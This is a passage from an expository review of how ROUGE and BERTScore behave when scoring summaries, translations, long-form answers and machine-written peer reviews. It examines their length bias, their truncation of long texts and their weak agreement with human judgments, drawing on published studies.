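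He et al. recommend reporting precision, recall and F1 together, or giving recall more weight in the F-measure. The first option seems safer, because recall can reward copying. When they submitted the whole news article as its own summary, BERTScore's recall rose from 0.266 to 0.332, while precision fell from 0.181 to −0.177 and F1 from 0.223 to 0.065.

Real summarisers also stop in mid-sentence. *Mind the Gap* (Conroy and Dang, 2008) studied the Document Understanding Conferences of 2005 to 2007, where systems had to answer a question from 25 to 50 news articles in at most 250 words. Human assessors separately rated each summary's content and five aspects of its language, such as grammar and coherence, from 1 to 5. When rating content, they were supposed to consider language only where it interfered with the information.

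In 2007, 17 of the 32 systems ended their summaries with a fragment:

| Average score | Complete last sentence | Fragment | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (1–5) | 3.88 | 3.24 | 0.011 |
| Content (1–5) | 2.79 | 2.46 | 0.021 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.098 | 0.092 | 0.408 |

People gave systems that cut off their last sentence significantly lower ratings, even for content, but these systems' ROUGE-2 scores were not significantly lower. The conferences used ROUGE recall, so developers had a reason to use every available word, because half a sentence can add matches but can't remove any. The systems that cut off their last sentence may also have been worse in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fragments. There could also be a real difference in ROUGE-2 scores that wasn't significant among 32 systems.

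Conroy and Dang also found a wider gap between ROUGE and human judgement. By 2007, the best systems were statistically level with human writers on ROUGE, but assessors rated every system significantly worse than the human writers on content. Part of this gap arose because the assessors had written the human summaries and rated their own more highly than their colleagues' (4.87 against 4.65 in 2007). The systems averaged below 3, so that bias is much too small to explain the whole gap. Conroy and Dang conclude that evaluating content separately from language is dangerous, because bad writing also makes a summary less informative to its readers.

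### Grammar, word order and repetition

Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, tested whether BERTScore scores a correct translation higher than an incorrect one when the reference is another correct translation. On a German-to-English test set, it did so 75.5% of the time, compared with 36.2% for BLEU. Its accuracy was 100% for ambiguous words, where a mistake produces an obviously different word, but 74% for verb tenses and moods, 43% for function words and 40% for punctuation. Some of these categories had very few examples, so 40% may mean two out of five.

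The failures with function words make sense because the content words all match. For the reference "You're crazy, aren't you?", one correct alternative was "You're crazy, right?" and one incorrect version was "You're crazy, or?".

In another experiment, Hanna and Bojar used sentences from essays by learners of English and left one to five errors uncorrected. BERTScore consistently scored these sentences lower than the fully corrected versions, and sentences with more errors scored lower still. But the uncorrected errors lowered the rescaled score by only 0.009 to 0.019. BERTScore can therefore detect bad grammar on average, but a small difference in wording could easily outweigh the effect of the errors.

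Word order affects the scores very differently. When Zmandar and colleagues swapped neighbouring words in financial summaries, ROUGE-1, unlike ROUGE-2, never scored the intact version higher. In a study by Sai and colleagues, BERTScore responded to jumbled words substantially differently from human raters, although BLEURT and MoverScore did well.

Findings on repetition differ with the amount of repeated text. He and colleagues found that repeating the last four words of a text up to 30 times raised its scores on several metrics based on language models, but not on ROUGE or BERTScore. Sai and colleagues repeated single phrases or sentences in summaries and found that most metrics' scores barely changed, although human ratings did. Clipping at least keeps ROUGE from rewarding the second copy, but BERTScore has no such safeguard.

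### Coherence between sentences

A critique can be hard to follow even when its individual sentences are good. When He and colleagues swapped whole sentences within summaries, BERTScore fell enough to pass their test, but ROUGE-2 fell only very slightly. ROUGE-2 counts word pairs, and moving a sentence changes only the pairs at its edges. Summary-level ROUGE-L ignores sentence order.

Sai and colleagues found that most of the metrics they tested, which included ROUGE-L and BERTScore, were insensitive to reordered sentences. Most were also insensitive to replacing nouns with pronouns, which left readers unable to tell what a word like "they" referred to.

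Insensitivity to order is partly an advantage for scoring critiques, because separate points can come in any order. But order matters within an argument. If the sentences in "The control group was too small. This makes the second result unreliable" were swapped, "this" would no longer refer to the small control group, but the ROUGE score would hardly change.

### Style, figurative wording and dialect

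Differences in style strongly affect BERTScore, sometimes more than errors do. Hanna and Bojar tested this on machine translations that contained real mistakes. Each had two correct versions, an independent human translation and a post-edit, in which a person had corrected the machine's output. With the independent translation as the reference, BERTScore scored the post-edit above the faulty machine translation at least 97% of the time for every type of error. When the post-edit was the reference instead, BERTScore scored the independent translation above the faulty one in only 44% to 50% of cases for most error types, and in 73% when the machine had left a word untranslated. BLEU did so in less than 13% of cases for every error type.

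The independent translation lost so often because the faulty one shared most of its wording with the post-edit. Two correct translations in this dataset had an average rescaled BERTScore of 0.587, while sentences with five errors in the essay experiment scored 0.812 because they and their references were edits of the same original sentence. A mediocre critique in the same register as the reference could therefore outscore a better one written more plainly or informally.

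Figurative wording has had much less attention. The error lists in He et al., Sai et al. and Karpinska et al. have no separate category for it. Saadany and Orăsan give one example from a real tweet, where the reference begins "Sweetie like clouds" and the translation begins "My love is like clouds". The translation conveys the right feeling, but its BERTScore is only 0.52. One example can't establish a pattern, but it is a reason for caution when scoring critiques of art, where writers use many comparisons.

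Sun and colleagues proposed that a metric should rate two dialect versions of a sentence as more similar than two sentences in one dialect with different meanings. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography* (2023) adapts this test to Swiss German. ROUGE can fail this test even on the difference between British and American spelling. Given the reference "The colour of the centre is grey", the American spelling "The color of the center is gray" has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.57, while the British sentence with "not" before "grey" has 0.93.

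*Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* (2024) reports Sun and colleagues' conclusion that metrics may penalise text in some dialects. *Assessing Thai Dialect Performance in LLMs with Automatic Benchmarks and Human Evaluation* (2025) describes another problem with ROUGE-L, which depends on splitting the text into words. When a dictionary lacks the dialect's vocabulary, the text is split wrongly and correct answers count as errors. In that study, native speakers rated the answers instead and could accept different spellings of words that sound the same.

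### Does combining metrics help?

He et al. advise researchers to use several metrics, since one can catch errors that another misses. In one of their examples, ROUGE-L caught a failure that UniEval missed. UniEval, which scores a summary by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about it, gave human summaries an average of 0.864, but gave 0.905 to a text that only claimed to be a coherent, consistent and relevant summary. ROUGE-L fell from 0.286 to 0.126.

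Combining metrics helps little unless they miss different errors. Conroy and Dang looked for the best weighted combination of seven ROUGE-type scores. With human and machine summarisers taken together, the combination raised the median correlation with the 2005 content ratings from 0.976, for the best single score, to 0.981. Adding BERTScore to ROUGE helps credit paraphrases, but it doesn't help detect a fault that a critique has invented, because neither metric checks claims against the work.

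### Are planted errors too artificial?

He and colleagues acknowledge that all the errors they tested are synthetic and may not represent those in real text. A summariser rarely negates sentences at random, and a metric that fails an artificial test may still rank real systems well. For example, BLEU passed all their translation tests, yet BERTScore correlates better with human judgments of translations.

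Several of the failures occur with text that nobody damaged on purpose. Working systems produced the fragments in the 2007 summaries, a real translation program produced the faulty translations that BERTScore preferred to correct ones, and real learners made the grammatical errors.

The evidence on reversed sentiment is mixed. Saadany and Orăsan also tested 1,700 tweets that Twitter's translation service had translated, some of them wrongly. For tweets originally in English, the average BERTScore fell steadily from translations with the right sentiment to those with one error and then two, a better result than on the planted errors. For tweets from Arabic and Spanish, the correct and incorrect groups were only 8 points out of 100 apart. Individual scores could also be badly wrong. One translation that had "anger" where the reference had "happiness" got a BERTScore of 0.89.

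The evidence for other failures, including ROUGE-2's weak response to reordered sentences and BERTScore's weak response to changed numbers, still comes only from constructed cases. Errors of this kind do occur in real texts. In three sets of human translations that Kim and colleagues examined, wrong names made up between 2.6% and 14.7% of the errors that annotators found. It is still unknown how often the metrics' weak response to such errors changes a comparison between real texts.

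A metric's insensitivity to an error matters only if the texts being compared differ in that error. If two systems always get numbers right, it doesn't matter that a wrong number would barely change BERTScore. Current language models rarely make the grammatical mistakes in these tests, so insensitivity to grammar probably matters less now than it did in 2008. But they can still make false criticisms in fluent prose, and a metric that compares the text only with a reference can't check whether those criticisms are true.

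## What does length do to the scores?

A long text isn't in itself a problem for ROUGE. In Lin's tests, ROUGE-2 scores matched human judgments more closely on 400-word summaries than on 50-word ones. But every system in a given test had the same length limit. Critiques rarely have one, so one reviewer may write two sentences and another two pages. These differences in length change both scores whether or not the longer critique is better, and BERTScore usually leaves out everything past a certain point in a long text.

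### Unequal lengths put a ceiling on F1

Suppose the candidate has m words and the reference has n. Each word can match only one word in the other text, so the number of matches cannot exceed the length of the shorter text. ROUGE-1's F1 is twice the number of matches divided by m + n, which gives

$$F_1 \le \frac{2\min(m,n)}{m+n}$$

A 380-word critique scored against a 54-word reference cannot get a ROUGE-1 F1 above 108/434, or 0.25, even if it contains every word of the reference. A 49-word critique of the same work could reach 98/103, or 0.95. It would need only 13 matching words to beat the long critique's best possible score, and many of those could be common words like "the", "is" and "of".

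The ceiling depends only on the ratio of the two lengths:

| Longer text ÷ shorter text | Highest possible ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.25 |

The ceiling is the same whichever text is longer. ROUGE-L has the same ceiling, because a common subsequence cannot be longer than the shorter text, and ROUGE-2's is almost identical. BERTScore has no such limit, because many tokens in one text can match the same token in the other, and even a poor match gets partial credit.

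It makes sense to penalise extra length in a summary, but the extra 326 words of a critique may be four more valid objections.

Dividing each score by its ceiling doesn't make the comparison fair. The result is the share of the shorter text that has a match in the longer one, and that share tends to grow with the longer text's length, because more words can match by accident.

F1 can also favour the longer candidate. By the same algebra as for truncated summaries, extra words raise F1 whenever the share of them that match is more than half the current F1. If a critique's F1 is 0.20, more than one matching word in ten is enough. Adding words to a candidate much shorter than its reference can therefore usually raise its score, even if they add no new content.

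### Recall rewards the longer text

Recall never falls when a candidate adds text, which is why whole news articles scored so highly as summaries of themselves.

The same issue affects the evaluation of SEA, a system for writing peer reviews (*Automated Peer Reviewing in Paper SEA*, 2024). For a sample of papers, Yu, Ding and colleagues had GPT-4 merge all the human reviews of each paper into one, and they trained a smaller model to do the same for the rest. They then trained a second model, SEA-E, to write a merged review from the paper alone. A version called SEA-EA writes a new review when another model estimates that the first one fits the paper badly.

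Yu and colleagues measured how comprehensive the output was by joining all the human reviews of a paper end to end into a single reference. Unlike best-reference scoring, this gives a candidate credit for points from several reviewers at once.

But the joined reference is very long. The papers from ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, had 3.9 reviews each on average, and a review averaged 594 tokens, so a typical joined reference had about 2,300. All the systems wrote much less than that. Their results on these papers, with scores out of 100, were:

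| System | Tokens per review | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B without further training | 614 | 13.48 | 22.55 | 83.79 |
| Mistral-7B trained on one human review per paper | 380 | 14.17 | 22.94 | 83.81 |
| Mistral-7B trained on reviews merged by GPT-3.5 | 649 | 19.40 | 29.26 | 83.29 |
| SEA-E | 793 | 23.28 | 34.29 | 84.04 |
| SEA-EA | 852 | 25.62 | 36.97 | 84.15 |

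Yu and colleagues take the gains, especially in recall, as confirmation that SEA writes comprehensive and constructive reviews. They attribute the poor scores of the model trained on single reviews partly to its short output, and say that a review's quality correlates positively with its length to some extent. That may well be true, but these scores can't show it, because recall tends to rise with length whether or not quality does.

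In the most telling comparison, between the third and fourth rows, SEA-E's reviews were 22% longer than those of the model trained on GPT-3.5's merged reviews, and its recall was 20% higher. Length could account for nearly all of that difference in recall. F1 doesn't correct for length here because low recall held it down. The averages imply a precision of about 0.6 or more for every system, far above any of the recalls.

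Length explains only part of the differences in the table. The untrained model wrote 614 tokens but had a lower recall than the model that wrote 380, so training on human reviews made the output more like them per word. SEA-EA's recall was 10% higher than SEA-E's with only 7% more text. It would have been fairer to ask every system for the same number of words, or to cut all the reviews to the same length before scoring.

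### A single error almost disappears

Leaving out "not" lowered ROUGE-1 recall from 1 to 0.875 in the earlier eight-word example. In a 400-word critique that otherwise matches its reference exactly, the same omission still reverses the verdict but lowers recall by only 1/400, or 0.0025. F1 falls by about half as much. Replacing ten other words with harmless synonyms would lower recall by 0.025, ten times as much as the omission.

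The omission may not lower the score. ROUGE-1 counts words over the whole text, regardless of which sentence they appear in. If "not" appears three times in the reference and four times in the candidate, dropping the one that matters from the candidate still leaves three matches. Precision rises slightly because the candidate has one fewer unmatched word.

BERTScore has the same weakness because it averages over tokens. If the omission lowers the best match for "not" from 0.95 to 0.60, recall over 400 tokens falls by 0.0009. If "not" appears elsewhere in the critique, the fall will probably be smaller, because greedy matching can use that one instead.

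Dilution matters less for errors that multiply as a text gets longer. If one word in fifty is wrong, the average effect is about the same in a paragraph as in a ten-page report. But a critique often depends on a few decisive statements, such as whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and a longer critique doesn't contain more of them.

### Longer texts offer more accidental matches

Zhang and colleagues defined BERTScore's greedy matching for sentences, where each token may have 20 possible matches. In a review, each token may have 400, and the highest of 400 similarities will usually be greater than the highest of 20, even if none of the tokens is relevant.

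A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that a token's cosines with unrelated tokens are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The highest cosine will average about 0.72 among 10 tokens, 0.80 among 100 and 0.84 among 400. The mean and standard deviation are invented, and the tokens of a real text are not independent, so only the direction of the change is reliable.

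Recall tends to rise as the candidate gets longer, because each reference token has more possible matches, and precision tends to rise with the length of the reference for the same reason. Two long critiques that make different points can therefore score fairly high. The rescaling baseline comes from pairs of random sentences and is probably too low for long texts, so unrelated long texts would tend to score above zero after rescaling.

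Contextual embeddings limit the problem when the same word has different meanings, but two reviews of machine-learning papers use words such as "method", "results" and "baseline" in very similar ways.

### How much of a long review does BERTScore use?

RoBERTa-large has a separate learned embedding for each position in a text, up to 512. Markers at the start and end take up two positions, which leaves 510 for the text. PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the documentation page for the original program, states that BERTScore is "undefined" for anything longer and that the program will cut the text off there. The program still returns a score, but only for the part of the text before the cutoff.

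English text usually has more tokens than words. At a typical 1.3 tokens per word, the program reaches its 510-token limit after about 390 words, so the other 610 words of a 1,000-word review have no effect on its BERTScore. Even if every word were a single token, the program would ignore the last 490 words.

The 47,602 human reviews in Yu and colleagues' collection average 603 tokens. Models split words into tokens differently, so this average isn't exactly comparable with the 510-token limit, but a large share of the reviews must exceed it.

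Where the text is cut also matters, because SEA's reviews start with a summary of the paper, then give strengths, weaknesses, questions, ratings and a decision. A program that reads only the first 510 tokens will most likely keep the summary and the praise but lose some of the criticism. Reviews of the same paper are also most alike in their summaries.

Joining the references makes this worse. If Yu and colleagues used the default model without splitting the texts, BERTScore compared each generated review with only the first 510 tokens of a reference about 2,300 tokens long. The average human review is longer than 510 tokens, so the comparison would usually have stopped before the second review began. The score would then depend on which review came first and couldn't measure how well SEA covered all the reviewers' points. ROUGE has no such limit, so the ROUGE and BERTScore columns in the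 same table may be based on different amounts of text.

For long texts, the documentation suggests XLNet, a model that accepts much longer inputs, but scores from different models are not comparable. Another implementation, Lightning AI's *BERT Score*, lets the user set the maximum length and trims anything beyond it, but a higher setting helps only if the model can handle the extra tokens. A researcher could also score a review in sections, but would then have to decide which sections to compare. A paper that reports BERTScore for long texts should at least state the limit and how many texts exceeded it.

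### Can ROUGE recognise a real answer?

The best evidence on longer texts comes from long-form question answering, where a system answers an open question with a paragraph. As with critiques, many different answers can be good. Much of the research uses ELI5, a dataset of questions (such as what causes traffic) and user replies from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, built a system that had the best results on a public ELI5 leaderboard, and then examined whether those results meant anything. They compared its ROUGE-L with that of two methods that don't answer the question at all. One copies the question five times, and the other returns a human answer to a randomly chosen different question. They used best-reference scoring, with about 12 human answers per question. On the 1,507 validation questions,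 the scores out of 100 were:

| Text | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG, an earlier system | 16.1 |
| Answer to a random question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, an earlier system | 18.5 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| Longest human answer, against the others | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |
| Most similar pair of human answers | 26.2 |

The copied question outscored both earlier systems. It contains the main nouns that an answer is likely to use, and repeating it helps with ROUGE-L in particular. A common subsequence has to keep the words in order, but with five copies it can take a word from late in the question in the first copy, then a word from earlier in the question in the second.

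The new system also beat the longest human answer by 3.2 points. Krishna and colleagues then asked volunteers to choose between the two in 203 comparisons. The volunteers preferred the human answer in 68% and the system's in 14%, and called the rest ties. Most of them were computer science students, often unfamiliar with the topics, so they were not ideal judges of accuracy. But they reported that the system's answers tended to drift off the subject.

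The human answers may score low partly because Reddit users can read the existing replies and deliberately add something different, which makes the references less alike. This explanation doesn't apply to peer reviews written independently, and it doesn't explain the scores of the copied questions and the irrelevant answers.

Krishna and colleagues also measured the effect of length directly, by cutting their system's answers to a fraction of their original length. In a second version, they repeated the shortened answer until it was as long as the original:

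| Share of answer kept | Average tokens kept | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-L with repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.2 | 17.4 | 18.2 |
| 20% | 37.0 | 20.8 | 21.1 |
| 50% | 93.4 | 23.4 | 23.6 |
| 100% | 187.3 | 24.4 | 24.4 |

Longer answers scored higher, but most of the gain came early. New words raised the score far more than repetition, which added little. Length also doesn't seem to be the system's only advantage on ROUGE-L, since the first 37 tokens of its answers scored higher than the complete answers of BART + DPR.

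In one test, ROUGE-L was consistent with the volunteers' judgments. When Krishna and colleagues replaced the documents their system consulted with random ones, the score barely changed, from 24.42 to 24.20, and the volunteers couldn't clearly tell the two sets of answers apart. To address the metric's faults, Krishna and colleagues suggest scoring each sentence separately and combining the results, with penalties for repetition and short answers.

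### Do the scores agree with experts on long answers?

Krishna and colleagues tested only ROUGE-L, with non-expert judges. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired specialists in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to choose the better of two answers and explain why. Some pairs had one human answer and one GPT-3 answer, and others had two human answers. The specialists spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and made 260 judgments on 140 pairs.

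Xu and colleagues combined their data with comparisons from Krishna and colleagues and from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searches the web before answering. They checked how often each metric gave the higher score to the answer that people preferred. They also tested a rule that picks the longer answer. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Comparisons | Pairs | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Longer answer |
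|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' choices | 129 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| WebGPT, human against model | 637 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| WebGPT, model against model | 1,923 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Krishna and colleagues, human against model | 419 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Krishna and colleagues, model against model | 370 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

Weighted by the number of pairs, ROUGE-L was right about 52% of the time, BERTScore 53% and the length rule 56%. The two metrics covered only 109 of the pairs the specialists judged, because the history questions had no spare answer to use as a reference. With so few pairs, 0.58 is hard to distinguish from guessing. The specialists agreed with one another about 80% of the time, which left a good deal for a metric to predict.

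Truncation can't explain BERTScore's poor results. Xu and colleagues ran it with RoBERTa-large, and fewer than 5% of all the comparisons involved a text too long for that model. The answers in the specialists' set averaged only about 100 words.

The length rule isn't a sensible measure of quality either. When people judged coherence, they preferred the shorter answer in 62% of the comparisons between WebGPT and human writers. The specialists may have favoured longer answers because they valued completeness. They gave it as a decisive reason 12 times in 50 explanations, compared with 6 times in 50 for WebGPT's non-expert judges. A longer answer has more room to be complete, but the rule would favour a rambling answer of the same length just as much.

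The quality of the references may also explain the weak agreement, since Xu and colleagues used Reddit answers, which the specialists did not consult when making their choices. *LFQA-E* (2024) used references that experts checked and consulted when judging the answers, but it still reports that automatic metrics fail at the task. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) collected 5,236 answers by large language models and human ratings for 2,079 of them. It found that answer length, answer style and question type can all bias automatic metrics.

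### Short references and longer answers

Mismatched lengths distort scores even when the texts are short. *LiteraryQA* (Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli, 2025) tested systems on questions about whole books. The reference answers average only 4.3 tokens, so a correct answer written as a 20-word sentence can score at most about 0.35 on ROUGE-1.

Two of the researchers rated seven systems' answers to 500 questions on a scale of 1 to 5. The Kendall correlation with the human ranking of the systems was 0.06 for ROUGE-L and 0.07 for BERTScore. Seven systems make only 21 pairs, and the 95% interval for ROUGE-L ran from −0.24 to 0.39, so the true correlation could be moderate. METEOR, an older metric that also matches word stems and synonyms, reached 0.44. Prometheus 2, a language model built to grade texts, reached 0.45 with the same references and 0.69 when it was also given a summary of the book.

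Bonomo and colleagues then grouped the answers from one system, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by how much they differed in length from the references. ROUGE-L and BERTScore were high when the lengths were close and low when they were far apart. METEOR and Prometheus 2 scores stayed fairly stable, which suggests that the answers that differed in length were not much worse.

Bonomo and colleagues attribute METEOR's better agreement with people to its use of stems and synonyms, but its treatment of length probably helped too. The original METEOR weights recall nine times as heavily as precision, so a correct answer loses little by being longer than the reference. That suits questions with four-word answers, but on critiques it would again reward writing more.

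## Can the scores tell a good peer review from a poor or irrelevant one?

BERTScore can usually distinguish a review of the right paper from a review of a different one. There is much less evidence that either BERTScore or ROUGE can distinguish a good review of that paper from a poor one. In several comparisons, reviews that people preferred or that did better on other tests scored no higher for similarity to the human reviews than the alternatives did.

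### Reviews scored against the wrong paper

The simplest check is the mismatched-reference test. A researcher scores a generated review against human reviews of the same paper, then against human reviews of a different paper. If the score hardly changes, most of it comes from features that all peer reviews share.

Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TreeReview*, ran this test on 80 machine-learning papers, half of them accepted and half rejected. Their system, TreeReview, breaks the task of reviewing into a tree of increasingly specific questions, answers them from the relevant parts of the paper and combines the answers into a review. They compared it with REVIEWER2, SEA-E and two ways of prompting a general-purpose language model. One prompt contained reviewing guidelines and example reviews, and the other contained an outline to fill in. Each paper had about four human reviews, and they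 used best-reference scoring. The results, out of 100, were:

| Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore, same paper | Fall | BERTScore, other papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVIEWER2 | 42.53 | 9.69 | 18.14 | 84.44 | 2.12 | 82.32 |
| SEA-E | 47.45 | 12.09 | 19.04 | 84.93 | 2.12 | 82.81 |
| Guidelines and examples | 49.66 | 14.70 | 22.67 | 85.29 | 2.63 | 82.66 |
| Outline | 44.85 | 10.55 | 18.27 | 83.89 | 1.79 | 82.10 |
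| TreeReview | 49.94 | 14.24 | 21.78 | 85.27 | 2.57 | 82.70 |

The last column is the same-paper score minus the fall. Two simplified versions of TreeReview scored within the same ranges.

Chang and colleagues call the differences between methods marginal and the fall small, and they conclude that such metrics miss what matters in a review. They may well be right, but the small fall is weaker evidence than it looks. They don't name the language model behind their BERTScores, but values in the mid-80s are typical of RoBERTa-large without rescaling. Rescaling with that model's baseline of about 83 would turn TreeReview's 85.27 into about 13 and its score against other papers into about −2. The fall of 2.57 points would therefore remove all of the review's advantage over unrelated text.

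This drop is surprisingly large, since even reviews of different papers should be more alike than random sentences from the web. The baseline of 83 is approximate, so the minus sign means little. Part of the drop could also come from the scoring rule. Chang and colleagues don't specify whether they also took the best of several scores when they compared a review with those of another paper. Using only one reference there would lower the score even if the subject stayed the same.

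The last column of the table is stronger evidence against BERTScore as a measure of quality. The prompt with guidelines scores 1.40 points higher than the outline prompt when the references are about the right paper, and still scores 0.56 points higher when they are about the wrong one. So about 40% of its lead doesn't depend on the paper under review, and probably comes from format and style, since an outline looks less like an ordinary review.

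The methods' ROUGE-1 scores span about seven points, which isn't negligible. But the top two are only 0.28 points apart, and their order reverses on ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L.

### What people and a language model preferred

Chang and colleagues also asked five people with reviewing experience to compare pairs of reviews on 20 of the papers. Two people judged each pair. A method got a full point if both preferred it, and each method got half a point if the judges disagreed or both saw a tie. TreeReview won 90% of the points against REVIEWER2 and 66% against the prompt with guidelines.

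The similarity scores agree with the first result, since TreeReview scores higher than REVIEWER2 on all four measures. They don't agree with the second, because the prompt with guidelines scores slightly higher than TreeReview on three of the four, though people more often preferred TreeReview. As with summaries, the scores are less reliable when systems are close in quality.

An LLM judge's ratings differed more sharply from BERTScore's rankings. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each paper and rated its reviews from 0 to 10 on eight qualities. It gave TreeReview the highest overall rating, 8.18, and rated REVIEWER2 and SEA-E consistently low. BERTScore ranked both above the outline prompt, whose reviews the judge rated 8.47 for constructiveness.

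The judge's ratings also call for some caution. REVIEWER2 and SEA-E run on small models, while the other methods used Gemini 2.0 Flash, an earlier model from the judge's family, so the ratings may be biased towards a familiar style. The ratings were very consistent over three runs, but that doesn't rule out bias.

### Why the right paper is easier to detect than a good review

An average fall in the score doesn't show how often a review of the right paper scores higher than a review of the wrong one. In *Do Methods Support the Claims?*, Ballakuraya, Mahyari and Srinivasan (2026) made this comparison for individual papers. They built a system that extracts the claims of novelty from a paper's introduction, checks whether the methods section supports them and writes a review. For 20 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, ten accepted and ten rejected, they computed the BERTScore between the human reviews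 and the system's review. They then did the same with the system's review of a different paper with the same outcome.

The matching review got the higher BERTScore for all 20 papers. If either review were equally likely to score higher, the chance of this would be about one in a million. With only 20 papers, the true success rate could be as low as about 83%, but the score clearly depends on the paper's subject.

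Ballakuraya and colleagues describe the gap as substantial, but they show it in a plot and don't state its size. Their p-value, below 0.001, doesn't reveal the size either, because a paired test depends on how consistent a difference is as well as how large. Suppose the matching review scored higher by only half a point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points in the difference. With 20 papers, the t-statistic would be about 11, which is very strong evidence of a difference even though the difference is small. Perfect discrimination is therefore compatible with the falls of about two points that Chang and colleagues found.

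The test was also easier than scoring ordinary reviews. Ballakuraya and colleagues merged the human reviews of each paper and sorted the concerns under four headings: novelty, methods, clarity and other issues. They organised the generated review the same way and compared summaries of the two. This removes most differences in format and style, so the subject of the paper has more influence on the score.

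A review can match its paper's subject without being any good. Suppose a human reviewer of a paper on traffic forecasting wrote "The traffic model needs a test on rural roads", and compare three candidates:

| Candidate | What it does | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The traffic model predicts speeds on city roads | describes the paper | 0.59 |
| Bad weather could make the traffic predictions wrong | raises another possible fault | 0.24 |
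| Some proteins in the sample may be mislabelled | discusses a different paper | 0.12 |

Both sentences about traffic score higher than the one about proteins, so the scores identify the right paper. But of the two traffic sentences, the one that offers no criticism scores more than twice as high as the one that does. BERTScore is also higher when the texts share a subject.

In full reviews, the opening summary probably makes it especially easy to match a review to the right paper. That summary would get extra weight because RoBERTa-large accepts at most 510 tokens, while the human reviews that Chang and colleagues used averaged 682.

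A test of quality would compare good and bad reviews of the same paper. Ballakuraya and colleagues had some of the data for a related test, because four scientists rated from 1 to 5 how well each generated review captured the human reviewers' concerns. The average rating was 3.29, but the two more experienced scientists averaged 3.75 and the other two 2.83. Ballakuraya and colleagues don't report whether the reviews with higher ratings also had higher BERTScores. That comparison would only have tested whether BERTScore measures agreement with the human reviewers, since the scientists didn't rate the quality of the criticism.

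### How alike are human reviews of the same paper?

Human reviews of the same paper can differ a lot, so resemblance to one of them is a weak sign of a review's quality. Teo and colleagues scored human reviews against other human reviews of the same paper, using 303 papers from three machine-learning conferences. The average BERTScore was only about 12 to 18 out of 100, depending on the conference and on whether the paper was accepted.

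These scores are rescaled, so they can't be compared directly with the 84 to 85 in the TreeReview results. With a baseline of 83, a rescaled score of 12 corresponds to a raw score of about 85, and 18 to about 86. Generated reviews with a raw score of 85.3 are therefore about as close to the human reviews as some human reviews are to each other, as far as results on different papers can be compared.

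The comparison slightly favours generated reviews, because each has one more reference to match than a human review does. Jackknifing would remove this advantage.

Teo and colleagues interpret the low scores as a sign that reviewers respond to papers in very different ways. That is plausible, but the score reflects differences in wording as well as opinion. Two reviewers could both complain about a small dataset and still get a low score because one wrote a sentence and the other a paragraph. Either way, the low agreement between humans leaves little room for BERTScore to measure quality, because scoring above that baseline is a strange goal for reviews, just as it is for summaries.

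Two systems that Teo and colleagues tested illustrate the problem. AgentReview has language models play the roles of reviewers, authors and conference chairs, and its reviews were the most similar to human ones overall. Teo and colleagues' own system, Multi-Layered Review (MLR), reads a paper three times before writing a review. It scored fairly low on every similarity measure except ROUGE-1.

Other tests favoured MLR. To compare the systems' verdicts with people's, Teo and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1, read each generated review and predict the score the reviewer would give the paper. They then computed the correlation between these predictions and the human reviewers' scores:

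| Conference | AgentReview | MLR |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2024 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| ICML 2025 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| ICLR 2025 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

AgentReview's text therefore resembled human reviews but gave little indication of which papers the reviewers liked. MLR also found more than 70% of the contradictions that Teo and colleagues had planted in papers' main claims, about four times as many as the next best system. Some of that advantage came from its language model, Claude Sonnet 4, because another system improved considerably when it used the same model.

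The gap was smaller on real errors. On 211 papers that their authors had withdrawn, MLR raised a problem similar to the stated reason for withdrawal in 26% of cases and AgentReview in 18%. When the review had to identify exactly the same problem, the figures were 16% and 6%. Four systems are too few to show a general relationship between similarity and error detection, and MLR's developers ran the comparison. But in this comparison, choosing the system most like human reviewers would have meant choosing one that found fewer errors.

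A difference in emphasis may explain part of this. In a separate analysis of what reviews comment on, human reviewers put more weight on clarity of communication and novelty, while MLR put more on the validity of the research. A review that mostly checks the argument will share fewer words with one that mostly criticizes the writing.

### Do comments that pass quality checks score higher?

*Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation* compares the similarity scores of individual comments that passed a set of checks with the scores of those that failed. Its system expands a reviewer's brief judgment, such as that a paper's novelty is good, into a full comment with support from that paper.

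To test this without human participants, the researchers divided 100 human reviews into separate comments. They reduced each comment to its topics and a label for strength or weakness, and asked twelve language models to expand these into comments again. Automatic checks followed in a fixed order:

- *Relevance*: does the new comment cover all the broad topics of the human comment?
- *Specification*: does it cover the finer topics too?
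- *Evidence*: is its evidence real, and does it support the judgment?
- *Reasoning*: does the argument connect the evidence to the judgment?

A comment reached each check only after passing the previous one. For each model, the researchers compared the average scores of the comments that passed a check with those that failed it. The number of models whose passing comments scored higher was:

| Check | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
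|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Specification | 11 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Evidence | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Hardly any comments failed the Reasoning check, at most two for any model, so it can't tell us anything.

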